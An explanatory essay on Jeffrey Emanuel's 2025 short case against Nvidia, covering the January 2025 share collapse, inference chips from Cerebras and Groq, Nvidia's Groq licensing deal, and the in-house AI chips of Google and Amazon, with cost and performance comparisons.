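# Jeffrey Emanuel's "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock": rival chips from startups and from Nvidia's own customers

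## What the essay argued in January 2025

"The Short Case for Nvidia Stock" is an essay of nearly 12,000 words about Nvidia, the American company that sold most of the chips for AI work. Jeffrey Emanuel, a software developer in Brooklyn, wrote it on 24 January 2025 and posted it on the blog of a small YouTube-transcription service he ran on the side. According to a MarketWatch profile from the following week, *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*, he had spent about ten years as an investment analyst, including at the hedge funds Millennium and Balyasny, and left Wall Street in 2021 to start a blockchain company. Emanuel argued that Nvidia's share price ignored several threats to its sales growth and profit margins. Much of his case concerned new chip designs from startups and chips that Nvidia's biggest customers were designing for themselves. On the Monday after he wrote it,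 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value, and some of the press partly credited Emanuel.

To sell a stock short is to bet that its price will fall. The investor borrows shares, sells them, and later buys shares to return to the lender. In an example from *An Introduction to Short Sales* (2026), a bulletin from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, an investor sells borrowed shares at $60, buys them back at $40 and keeps the $20 difference, less costs. If the price rises to $80 instead, the investor loses $20 a share, and the possible loss is unlimited because a price can keep rising. A short seller can therefore be right about a company's troubles and still lose badly if the shares rise first. Emanuel told MarketWatch that he never held a short position in Nvidia. But he offered his services to hedge funds at the end of the essay, and within a week they were paying him $1,000 an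 hour.

### Nvidia's position and its advantages

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. AI companies use them for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. The largest buyers were the hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta that run very large data centres.

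Emanuel put Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, at about 75%. For the top data-centre chips he put it at 90% or more, so the H100, a GPU selling for close to $40,000, would cost Nvidia about $4,000 to make. He compared these margins with those on DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. Only three large companies make DRAM, yet their gross margins average in the 20% range and reach about 60% in the best years.

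Emanuel reckoned that Nvidia's shares cost about 20 times its estimated sales for 2025. Even if Nvidia had kept 75 cents of every dollar of sales and spent nothing on research, salaries or tax, it would have needed almost 27 years of sales at the 2025 level to earn back what a buyer paid. Only several years of fast growth at high margins could justify such a price.

Emanuel wrote that Nvidia's rival AMD sold GPUs that cost roughly half as much for the same raw calculating speed, yet was still barely competitive in large data centres. He attributed much of Nvidia's ability to charge high prices to software. Nvidia's drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls a chip, worked reliably on Linux, while AMD's had a bad reputation. Programmers had tuned the popular AI libraries for Nvidia's chips, and the specialists who wrote the fastest code worked in CUDA, Nvidia's own programming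 system. Nvidia also had the best interconnect, the links that let many chips work together on one model. It acquired that technology by buying the Israeli company Mellanox, in a deal that Emanuel dated to 2019 and priced at $6.9 billion. The profits from these advantages paid for research that kept Nvidia ahead.

Interconnect matters most in training. Thousands of GPUs each work on a piece of the job, and they must exchange results before any can start the next step. Slow links therefore hold up the whole cluster and leave expensive GPUs idle. Emanuel wrote that inference can use "just a handful of GPUs", as long as they have enough memory for a compressed copy of the model.

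That was too strong even at the time, and the evidence was in a document that Emanuel discussed at length, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, served its V3 model to users. DeepSeek split inference into prefill, in which the model reads the input, and decode, in which it writes the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The smallest unit for prefill had 32 GPUs, and the smallest for decode had 320. Most layers of V3, a "mixture of experts" model, contain 256 specialised sub-networks, or experts. Each token goes to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. DeepSeek spread these experts over many GPUs, so the tokens had to travel between chips in layer after layer, through Nvidia's NVLink inside each server and InfiniBand, Mellanox's speciality, between servers. DeepSeek later cut the decode unit to 144 GPUs, still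 far more than a handful, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

DeepSeek chose these large units to serve many people quickly, and a smaller group of chips can run the model for a few users. But Emanuel went further and wrote that V3 could fit on two consumer graphics cards, because only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) are active at once. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay within reach. Stored at one byte each, the 671 billion parameters would not fit on eight of DeepSeek's 80-gigabyte GPUs. Defending itself that week, Nvidia told MarketWatch that inference "requires significant numbers of Nvidia GPUs and high-performance networking". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's practice supports the claim. This weakens Emanuel's case because Nvidia's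 interconnect keeps more of its value as spending moves towards inference, but it also helps his case because any new design that needs fewer links keeps more of its value too.

### The hardware argument, step by step

Emanuel began with Nvidia's profits. For years Nvidia worked in a fairly small market, against rivals without the money to catch up. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, some of the richest companies in the world became ready to spend many billions on AI, and Nvidia was collecting most of the profit. Any company that could avoid paying Nvidia's margin would save a great deal of money. Emanuel summed up his argument as "Markets find a way" and drew on historical examples. The Wright brothers perfected the aeroplane before anyone else, but he estimated that their company, in all its later forms, was worth no more than $10 billion.

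Emanuel argued that a newcomer need not match Nvidia's interconnect if it can make interconnect matter less. Cerebras, a startup, builds one enormous chip from a whole silicon wafer, which a factory would normally cut into many chips, so data that would otherwise pass between GPUs stays on a single piece of silicon. Groq, another startup, designs chips only for inference, and every operation on them takes an exactly predictable time. Emanuel thought a company that did only inference could still be a threat to Nvidia, because new "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which takes far more inference and makes users wait. In his conclusion he credited both startups with getting round the interconnect problem, though he had explained only how Cerebras did so. Predictable timing makes chips easier to program and keep busy, but it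 does not by itself remove the need to link them.

A handful of customers, the hyperscalers, supplied most of Nvidia's high-margin revenue, and Emanuel wrote that every one of them was designing custom silicon, meaning AI chips for its own data centres. Those chips could be worse than Nvidia's and still be worth building, since a company that builds its own does not pay Nvidia's margin. Emanuel told MarketWatch that this point finally convinced him. His evidence varied widely by company. Google was on the sixth generation of its chips, and Amazon was preparing a cluster of more than 400,000 of its own for the AI company Anthropic. Microsoft and OpenAI had made announcements. He mostly guessed at what Apple, a secretive company, might be doing, and he mentioned Meta's chips only in a list near the end.

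The last step in the argument is that rivals can use the same manufacturer as Nvidia. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's chips using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and it will work for anyone who pays enough in advance and guarantees a certain volume. Emanuel reasoned that a rich company could hire some of Nvidia's designers and have a chip in two to three years, made with the same production process that Nvidia used. The chip might be worth having even if it were less than half as advanced as the H100.

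Each step is plausible, and together they make a good case that rivals could build usable chips. But those chips would hurt Nvidia only if they replaced purchases from Nvidia. A company short of computing power may build its own chips and still buy every GPU it can get, and Emanuel noted that Amazon was spending billions on both. He also did not ask how much spare capacity TSMC had. TSMC makes chips for outside customers, but that is of limited use to a newcomer if earlier customers have already booked the production lines.

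### What Emanuel predicted and what he left open

Emanuel ended with five "vectors of attack" on Nvidia. Three concerned hardware: new chip designs, customers making their own chips, and manufacturing open to anyone with the money. The other two were software that runs on any maker's hardware and more efficient AI models. He thought at least one of the five would likely do meaningful damage to Nvidia's margins or growth, and that the share price reflected none of these risks.

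A prediction that at least one of five things will happen can be likely to come true even if each one is unlikely. If each threat had a 20% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Emanuel gave no such numbers, and his five threats do depend on one another. Open manufacturing is hardly a separate threat, since it can hurt Nvidia only through the startups and customers who order chips from TSMC. He also never said how large a change would count as meaningful.

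Emanuel came closest to estimating the shortfall when he asked what would happen if sales grew by 85% instead of more than 100%, and if the gross margin slipped from 75% to 70%. A company with $100 of sales and $75 of gross profit would make $150 of gross profit if its sales doubled and its margin held. With 85% growth and a 70% margin, it would make $129.50, about 14% less than the optimists expected but still 73% more than the year before. Emanuel worried that a price of 20 times sales left no room for even this very mild disappointment.

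Emanuel gave no date or target price. He came closest to a timetable when he wrote that Cerebras and Groq could cut into the revenue growth that investors expected over the next two to three years. He also gave the main counterargument to his case, which is that if demand for AI grew steeply enough, it would soon offset even a large one-off gain in efficiency, and Nvidia's lead might protect it. Emanuel shared the enthusiasm for AI and expected it to change nearly every part of the economy within ten years, but he doubted that one chip company would keep most of the profit.

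Nvidia's margin could fall by several points, as Emanuel expected, while its sales grew so fast that anyone who had shorted the shares still lost money.

### The fall of 27 January 2025

On the morning of Saturday, 25 January, 35 people were reading the essay on Emanuel's blog. By that night there were 1,500 at a time, and the traffic at one point brought the site down. MarketWatch reported that the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant had shared it with their combined 4.4 million followers on X. A thread by a Dropbox executive that pointed to it drew more than 13 million views. Software developers liked it too. Simon Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, called it excellent and thought that even its broader title on the forum Hacker News undersold it.

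On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. The Reuters report *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) put the loss at $593 billion, more than double the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street. It attributed the fall to DeepSeek and did not mention Emanuel. However, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called the essay a "candidate for the most impactful short research report ever", and TechRadar's *Is CoreWeave another WeWork?*, a later article about Emanuel's next target, said the essay had helped cause the crash.

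It is hard to credit the essay with the fall in Nvidia's shares because investors got the DeepSeek news over the same weekend. DeepSeek had released V3 in December, saying its training cost about $5.6 million, and then released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, on 20 January. Nvidia's shares still ended that week higher. By the Monday, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Marco Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, places the market's response between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model, including Emanuel's essay, had circulated. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, also notes that companies were reporting earnings at the time, and he does not try to estimate how much of the fall each cause explains.

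Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* suggested another explanation, that traders had learned of President Trump's plan for tariffs on chips from Taiwan, which he announced later that Monday. This would explain why the stock fell a week after R1's release and did not fall again once the plan was public, but the author admitted that he could not prove it. Emanuel noted that San Jose, close to Nvidia's headquarters, had more people reading his essay on the Saturday night than any other city. He suspected that many were Nvidia employees who then sold shares they had held for years. A few such sellers can move the price because the latest trades set it for everyone. But many people in San Jose work for other technology companies, and a map of readers does not show who sold.

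Broadcom fell 17.4% and Marvell 19.1% that day, Carew and colleagues reported. Both companies help hyperscalers turn their own chip designs into working products, so they should have held up better than Nvidia if investors had been acting on Emanuel's argument about custom silicon. Power companies also fell, Vistra by 28.3% and Constellation by 20.8%, although a data centre needs electricity whoever designs its chips. These losses fit a fear that AI would need less computing overall. Emanuel had raised that fear when he discussed DeepSeek, but by Monday morning investors could have come across it almost anywhere.

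## Cerebras and Groq: the startups' chips and what became of them

Cerebras and Groq competed on speed. Their chips generated a model's answers many times faster than GPUs did because they kept the model in a faster kind of memory, which also made their systems so expensive.

### Why memory limits the speed of decode

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip first has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). If the system serves one request at a time, it reads all 140 GB for every token.

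Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of HBM, the large memory that sits beside the processor, and reads it at about 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second. The model needs two H100s, which together read 6.7 TB per second. They take about 21 milliseconds to read the model's 140 GB, so they can generate at most about 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token would take them less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the expensive arithmetic circuits are idle for nearly all of that time.

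Operators can get around this limit by spreading the model over more GPUs. Eight H100s would raise the ceiling to about 190 tokens per second. Operators can also batch requests, which means reading the parameters once and using them for many requests together. Batching makes each token far cheaper, but it doesn't give any individual user a faster answer.

Cerebras and Groq instead used SRAM, memory built into the chip itself, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A Cerebras wafer holds about 44 GB of it, according to *Cerebras vs Nvidia*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Cerebras puts the wafer's memory bandwidth at 21,000 TB per second, more than 6,000 times that of an H100. At that rate, memory alone would allow about 150,000 tokens per second on the 70-billion-parameter model. Emanuel reported about 1,500 from Cerebras's public service, 1% of that figure, so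 something other than memory bandwidth was limiting the speed, probably the time spent moving results between cores and between wafers.

SRAM takes up a lot of chip area because it usually needs six transistors for each bit, while the memory in HBM needs one transistor and a capacitor. Even a huge chip therefore holds little SRAM.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chips needed to hold 140 GB |
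|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB of HBM | 3.35 TB per second | 2 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | 21,000 TB per second | 4 |
| Groq's first chip | 0.23 GB of SRAM | 80 TB per second | 609 |

Sacra puts the price of a Cerebras system at about $2 million, so four would cost $8 million. At Emanuel's price of close to $40,000 for an H100, the same money would buy 200 GPUs with 16,000 GB of memory between them. Cerebras can offset some of this cost by serving many people at once, which it advertised in 2024. But each request also needs memory for the key-value cache, the model's record of the text so far. For Meta's Llama 70B models at 16 bits, the cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token, so a request with 100,000 tokens needs about 33 GB. Four wafers have 36 GB left once they hold the model, which is enough for one such request.

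Fast chips therefore suit customers who will pay extra for a quick answer. Emanuel expected reasoning models to create many such customers. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, similarly told SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, that a faster model can reason for longer in the same time and so give a better answer. His example was AlphaSense, a customer that used the speed to search more documents.

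### Testing the essay's figures for Cerebras

Silicon wafers always have some defects, and on a single giant chip one defect could ruin the whole chip. Cerebras divides its wafer into hundreds of thousands of tiny cores, including spares. The wiring routes data around any faulty core, and each one wastes a few hundredths of a square millimetre of silicon.

Emanuel's figures for size are right. Cerebras's WSE-3 has an area of 46,225 square millimetres and the H100 has an area of 814, so the WSE-3 is about 57 times as large. His figure for speed is less sound. He wrote that the Cerebras chip could do about 32 times the FLOPS (floating-point operations per second, the usual measure of raw calculating speed) of an H100, and called this an "apples-to-apples" comparison.

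It almost certainly was not. Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOPS for the WSE-3 at 16 bits, which is 31.6 times Nvidia's highest figure for the H100, 3.96 petaFLOPS. But Nvidia's figure is for 8-bit numbers, which are easier to multiply, and it assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. At 16 bits and without skipping, an H100 reaches 0.99 petaFLOPS, which would make the ratio about 126. That ratio is too favourable to Cerebras, because its 125 petaFLOPS also depends on skipping zeros, which may inflate the figure by a factor of eight. If so, a like-for-like ratio is nearer 16, and the wafer does less arithmetic per square millimetre than the H100. That would be unsurprising, since so much of the wafer's area is memory.

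None of this matters much for decode, where arithmetic is not the bottleneck. The speed of 1,500 tokens per second is better evidence because anyone could try the service. It is about 30 times the maximum for two H100s serving one request and about eight times the maximum for eight H100s.

Emanuel's claim that Cerebras had got round the interconnect problem also holds up fairly well. The 70-billion-parameter model does not fit on one wafer, but Cerebras can put a quarter of its layers on each of four. Each wafer has to send only the output of its last layer to the next wafer. For a Llama 70B model that is 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes per token, which an ordinary network can carry. Larger models need more wafers, and DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters at one byte each, would fill 16.

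### Groq's fixed timetable

Groq calls its chip a language processing unit (LPU). Emanuel wrote that Groq called it a "tensor processing unit" (TPU), which is Google's name for its own AI chip. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, had helped design Google's chip.

On a GPU, the time an operation takes can vary. The data may or may not be in a nearby cache, and many tasks compete for the same memory and links, so the hardware decides while running which goes first. Groq removed the parts that make these decisions. Its chip is "deterministic", meaning that the compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, works out in advance the exact clock cycle of every operation and the location of every piece of data. The chip uses no time or silicon to settle conflicts because the compiler's schedule has none.

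Groq had to extend the timetable to the links between chips because a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs more than 600 of its chips, which hold only 0.23 GB each. The timetable fixes when data will arrive, so the sending and receiving chips don't need to exchange messages to arrange the transfer. Emanuel credited Groq with getting around the interconnect problem, but Groq's design creates a much bigger interconnect problem than a GPU has, then solves it with scheduling.

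Emanuel wrote that Groq reached over 500 tokens per second on Llama models, and 1,320 with speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so correct guesses yield several tokens for one reading of the parameters. Emanuel called the 1,320 "on par with Cerebras" but didn't say whether Cerebras's 1,500 also relied on speculative decoding, so it is hard to tell how close the two designs were.

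Emanuel's price for a single Groq server, $2 million to $3 million, is odder. A Groq server holds eight chips, and at that price the 77 servers needed for the 16-bit model would cost more than $150 million, so he was probably thinking of a full rack or something larger. He argued that the server would still cost far less per request if it stayed busy, but he didn't calculate the cost per request, which mattered most for Nvidia's margins.

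### Cerebras on the stock market

Cerebras first applied for a stock-market listing in 2024. Its filing showed that one customer, the Abu Dhabi company G42, had provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. Cerebras withdrew the application in 2025 and tried again in 2026 with a much bigger customer, OpenAI. In its first-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) valued their multi-year contract for 750 megawatts of computing capacity at more than $20 billion. The company listed in the second quarter and raised $6.4 billion, which it called a record for a chip company.

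Cerebras used to sell machines to national laboratories, as Sacra describes, but since 2024 it has increasingly run them itself and charged customers by the token. In August 2026 it began to power an "Ultrafast" tier of OpenAI's API, which by Cerebras's account runs OpenAI's most capable model at up to 14 times the speed. So the wafers can serve frontier models despite their limited memory.

Cerebras (2026) reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 of $210.8 million under standard accounting rules and "core" revenue of $230.9 million. The core figure leaves out some money that passes through the company. It also adds back the cost of warrants, or rights to buy Cerebras shares, that the company gives to large customers and accountants treat as a discount. Core revenue was 70% higher than a year earlier, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost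 Cerebras Systems stock*. All the growth came from the cloud service. Under standard rules, hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

Press reports disagreed about whether Cerebras had made money. Reuters reported a profit in the headline of *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026), while 24/7 Wall St. reported a loss of 67 cents a share under standard accounting rules. Reuters was presumably using an adjusted measure. Even by its own adjusted figures, Cerebras lost 14 cents on operations for every dollar of revenue.

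The Chinese financial news service Yicai put Cerebras's gross margin at 20% in *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), when analysts had expected 35.7%. In August, Cerebras (2026) had forecast a core gross margin of 38% to 40% for the quarter. The 20% is probably the figure under standard accounting rules, and it can be roughly reconciled with Cerebras's forecast. Adding back $36.4 million of warrants and removing about $16 million of pass-through revenue and the same amount of cost raises the margin from 20% to 34%. Pay in shares for the staff who build and run the machines could account for most of the remaining gap.

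Both numbers are far below Nvidia's margin of about 75%. Part of the gap is temporary, because Cerebras did not have enough data-centre space and was renting back capacity it had earlier installed for a customer. Quartz (2026) reported that Cerebras's finance chief said this would take 10 to 15 percentage points off the cloud business's core margin for the rest of 2026, and gave a long-term target of at least 60%, which is still below Nvidia's margin.

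Cerebras's order backlog was $26.1 billion at the end of September, up from $25.4 billion three months before. Feldman said a significant portion was OpenAI's. OpenAI's contract, worth more than $20 billion, would make up about three quarters of the backlog. Cerebras has replaced one dominant customer with another, and OpenAI is designing its own chip. Cerebras expected core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026, and at that rate it would need about 27 years to fill its orders. Feldman planned to triple revenue in 2027, with 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity due by the end of that year.

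Microsoft became a customer that autumn. Cerebras gave few details beyond saying that revenue should begin in the first quarter of 2027. Amazon and Oracle had already agreed to offer Cerebras's service on their clouds. Wheatley pointed out that the backlog had hardly grown, which did little to ease worries that these deals were small. According to *Cerebras电话会* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the August call with analysts, that month's backlog figure left out any orders from Amazon and the other hyperscalers. The figure may therefore not have been a good guide to the size of those deals. Cerebras's shares, which had fallen below their listing price, still rose about 17%.

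Cerebras is very small compared with Nvidia. In its quarter to October 2025, a year before the Cerebras results, Nvidia (2025) had revenue of $57.0 billion, about 250 times Cerebras's quarterly core revenue. Nvidia's sales had grown by $10.3 billion since the previous quarter, more than ten times the sales Cerebras expected for the whole of 2026. Emanuel had allowed two or three years for the startups to cut into Nvidia's growth. Nearly two years in, Cerebras had a product that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted, but it was too small to make a visible difference to Nvidia's sales.

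### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Groq never went public. On 24 December 2025 it announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology and that Ross would move to Nvidia, along with Groq's president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Groq would remain a separate company under a new chief executive and keep running its cloud service. Three months earlier, investors had valued the company at $6.9 billion.

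The press put the price at $20 billion, citing a Groq investor. Nvidia's annual report lists $13 billion and $4 billion, and this $17 billion total is more reliable because it comes from audited accounts. The $3 billion difference may be rounding, or pay that depends on the engineers staying, which accounting rules treat as wages in later years rather than part of the price. Even $17 billion is about two and a half times Groq's September valuation, for a licence that Groq can in principle also sell to others.

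The form of the deal caused trouble. A company that buys a large rival in the United States must normally notify the antitrust authorities and wait before closing. Taking a non-exclusive licence and hiring people generally don't count as a purchase, so a company can get a rival's technology and team while the rival continues to exist on paper. US senators raised antitrust concerns about the deal in a letter, and in October 2026 former Groq engineers sued over it. By early December, neither the letter nor the lawsuit had undone the deal.

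### How Groq 3 LPX works

Nvidia turned the technology into a product within months. Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 LPUs with about 128 GB of SRAM in total. It works alongside racks of Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's 2026 generation. The GPUs handle prefill, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, and then the two kinds of chip share decode.

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part looks back over the text so far using the key-value cache, which grows with every token and can reach tens of gigabytes for one long request. Attention and its cache stay on the GPUs, which have plenty of HBM. The feed-forward part, which includes the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, uses the same fixed parameters however long the text is, and these are stored in the LPUs' SRAM. For every new token, the work passes from GPU to LPU and back at each layer. This arrangement eases SRAM's worst weakness,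 its small capacity, but requires very fast links between the two kinds of chip, and Nvidia was already good at interconnect.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured about 3,400 tokens per second from Groq 3 LPX on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with a context of 100,000 tokens. An H100 reading 31 billion parameters at one byte each could generate at most about 108 tokens per second for one request, even if it didn't have to read the context. The result is more impressive because the context is long, and long contexts are where an SRAM-only system runs out of memory. But Gemma 4 31B is a small model for 2026, and the speed for one user doesn't measure what each token costs to produce.

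Cerebras was moving in the same direction. AMD (2026) announced a joint inference system in which AMD's GPUs do the prefill and Cerebras's wafers do the decode. 杨 reported that Cerebras told analysts this would give five times the output at the same speed, with the first systems due in the last quarter of 2026. In both of these systems, a customer who buys the fast chip also needs GPUs, whereas Emanuel had expected the new designs to replace GPUs.

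### Proof of the idea, or the end of a rival?

Nvidia's deal with Groq is strong evidence that Emanuel was right about the technology. Nvidia had more chip designers and more money than anyone else in the business, and it knew better than any outsider what its own GPUs could do. It still paid $17 billion for a different way to run decode. It then built a product around the design, which it could have shelved if it had only wanted to get rid of a competitor.

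The deal with Nvidia did remove a competitor, though. Groq kept its name and its cloud service but lost its founder and many of the engineers who would have designed its next chips. Another company could license the same technology but would still lack the people who understood it best. Cerebras may have gained from this, because customers who wanted very fast inference from a company other than Nvidia now had fewer suppliers to choose from.

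For a short seller, the second effect matters more. Emanuel treated a better design as a threat to Nvidia's profits but did not consider that Nvidia might use those profits to buy the design. $17 billion was about four weeks of Nvidia's revenue in the autumn of 2025.

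## The in-house chips of Nvidia's largest customers

Nvidia could license Groq's design and hire its engineers, but it could not do the same with Google or Amazon. Both companies could pay for new generations of chips year after year, and each was certain to have at least one large buyer for its chips, namely itself.

### How a worse chip can be cheaper

Emanuel wrote that Amazon's chips only had to be "good enough", since Amazon could supply itself without a profit margin. At a gross margin of *m*, a chip that costs $1 to make sells for 1/(1 − *m*) dollars, which is $10 at a 90% margin and $4 at 75%. An in-house chip that costs the same to make but has half the performance would therefore cost a fifth as much per unit of work as the purchased chip at a 90% margin, and half as much at 75%. It would break even with a tenth of the purchased chip's performance at 90% and a quarter at 75%.

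The 75% figure is the better guide. Data-centre products made up nearly 90% of Nvidia's sales in late 2024. With a 90% margin on those products, the company's overall margin would have been about 80% even if its other products had earned nothing.

The sum also leaves out what the customer pays a design partner, usually Broadcom. Google decides what its chip should compute and how, and Broadcom helps turn that into a physical layout, supplies the circuits for the high-speed links, and handles much of the work with the factory. Broadcom charges its own margin, so a customer that leaves Nvidia still pays another company a profit. The customer must also pay for the engineers who design the chip and write its software, and for the electricity and building space that a slower chip takes up.

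Suppose the partner keeps a 50% margin, design and software cost $2 billion, and every chip draws 700 watts, as an H100 does. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering one chip for five years costs about $2,450. At $12 million per megawatt, its share of the building costs another $8,400. The costs below use Emanuel's prices for the H100 and an in-house chip half as fast.

| Cost of one H100's worth of work | One H100 | Two in-house chips, 1 million built | Two in-house chips, 100,000 built |
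|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | $4,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Margin of Nvidia or the partner | $36,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Design and software | Included in Nvidia's margin | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Building and electricity | $10,850 | $21,700 | $21,700 |
| Total | $50,850 | $41,700 | $77,700 |

On these assumptions, the fivefold advantage shrinks to a saving of 18% for a company that builds a million chips. A company that builds 100,000 would have spent less by buying from Nvidia. The argument is therefore strongest for Google and Amazon, which can use huge numbers of chips and also rent them out.

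### Nvidia's reply, and the independent tests

Nvidia replies that when electricity is scarce, output per watt matters more than the chip's price. A company with a fixed power supply can't plug in two slow chips where one fast chip would go. In the example above, filling a 700-watt slot with the in-house chip instead of an H100 saves $30,000 but halves the output. An H100 rented out around the clock at $2 an hour brings in $87,600 over five years, so a company that chose the slower chip would give up $43,800 in revenue to save $30,000.

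The reply is sound as long as the in-house chip does less work per watt than Nvidia's. Nvidia (2026) reports that its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, produces up to 50 times the output per megawatt of its older Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100. That figure doesn't settle the question, because a buyer choosing between Nvidia and Google needs a comparison with Google's chips.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, contains the first outside test of inference on Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation chip. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. Ironwood therefore produced 23% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 52% more than the B300.

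The price of buying or renting Ironwood includes Google's margin, which SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* separates from the cost of the hardware. In a test with 256 requests running at once, Ironwood's lead over the B200 was 50.4% at the customer's cost and 76.7% at Google's own. These figures imply that a customer's total cost is only about 17% higher than Google's, a gap Google could narrow by cutting its prices further.

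Amazon's Trainium3 followed in November 2026. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, found that Trainium3 and Google's chips were "trading blows or even winning" against the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens. The test they used, AgentX, replays real coding sessions in which an AI agent reads far more than it writes. The median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives Trainium3 a 4% lead over the GB300 rack in one comparison and up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar elsewhere, though Nvidia's rack began its answers sooner.

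That lead may not last. Amazon submitted the Trainium3 results itself, they were still a preview, and the test left out Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. A week later Amazon began renting out Vera Rubin machines, which it said had two and a half times the inference performance of the GB300. If the new machines cost less than two and a half times as much to run as the GB300, Nvidia has already improved on the figure that Trainium3 beat.

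In an earlier comparison, however, Nvidia's chip was far cheaper to use. Aigazine reports that Artificial Analysis found that running Llama 3.3 70B cost $1.06 per million tokens on the H100 and $5.13 on Google's TPU v6e, the sixth-generation chip Emanuel's essay discusses. Artificial Analysis used rental prices, and the v6e has only 32 GB of memory, so a 70-billion-parameter model has to be spread over several chips. Google has since given its chips far more memory, but the result suggests that when the essay appeared, an outside customer had little reason to switch to TPUs for this kind of work.

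### Google's tensor processing units

The central part of Google's TPU is a large grid of simple circuits, 256 by 256 in Ironwood. Each circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Numbers pass from one circuit to the next, so the chip accesses memory less often. Google also has its own interconnect, which links each Ironwood chip directly to its neighbours and joins up to 9,216 chips into one system. Nvidia's advantage in interconnect, so important in Emanuel's account of AMD, was therefore much weaker against Google.

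Emanuel wrote that Google had briefly sold TPUs to outsiders but had used all of them internally "for the past several years". This is wrong if it means that only Google could use them. Google Cloud has rented out TPUs since 2018, and six months before the essay, Apple disclosed that it had trained the language models for Apple Intelligence on them. The mistake made Emanuel's case look weaker than it was, because customers could already rent TPUs instead of GPUs, even though the chips stayed in Google's buildings.

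Ironwood reached general availability in late 2025 with roughly six times the memory of the previous generation. Google has since split the line into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, reported that Google had begun selling physical TPUs to several firms for use outside its own data centres. They also reported that Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3, which they considered the two best models in the world, relied mostly on Google's and Amazon's chips for training and inference.

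Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was the biggest outside customer for Google's TPUs. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of them. Broadcom was to sell it about 400,000 of these directly for about $10 billion, or about $25,000 each, according to Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*. Anthropic's commitments then grew. In *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, Parekh (2026) used Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing to count $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom. Another $114.5 billion was for Google Cloud, though the filing doesn't break out how much of that is for TPUs.

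Much of this money has not been paid yet, and Anthropic is borrowing some of it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. Broadcom is in effect lending Anthropic the money to use Broadcom's chips, so its sales to Anthropic depend on Anthropic's future revenue.

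Meta, OpenAI and Oracle also became customers for Google's TPUs, according to *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026). Press reports in February 2026 described Meta's agreement as a multiyear rental deal worth billions of dollars. In 2027, Oracle will become the first large rival of Google Cloud to offer the eighth-generation TPUs in its own cloud.

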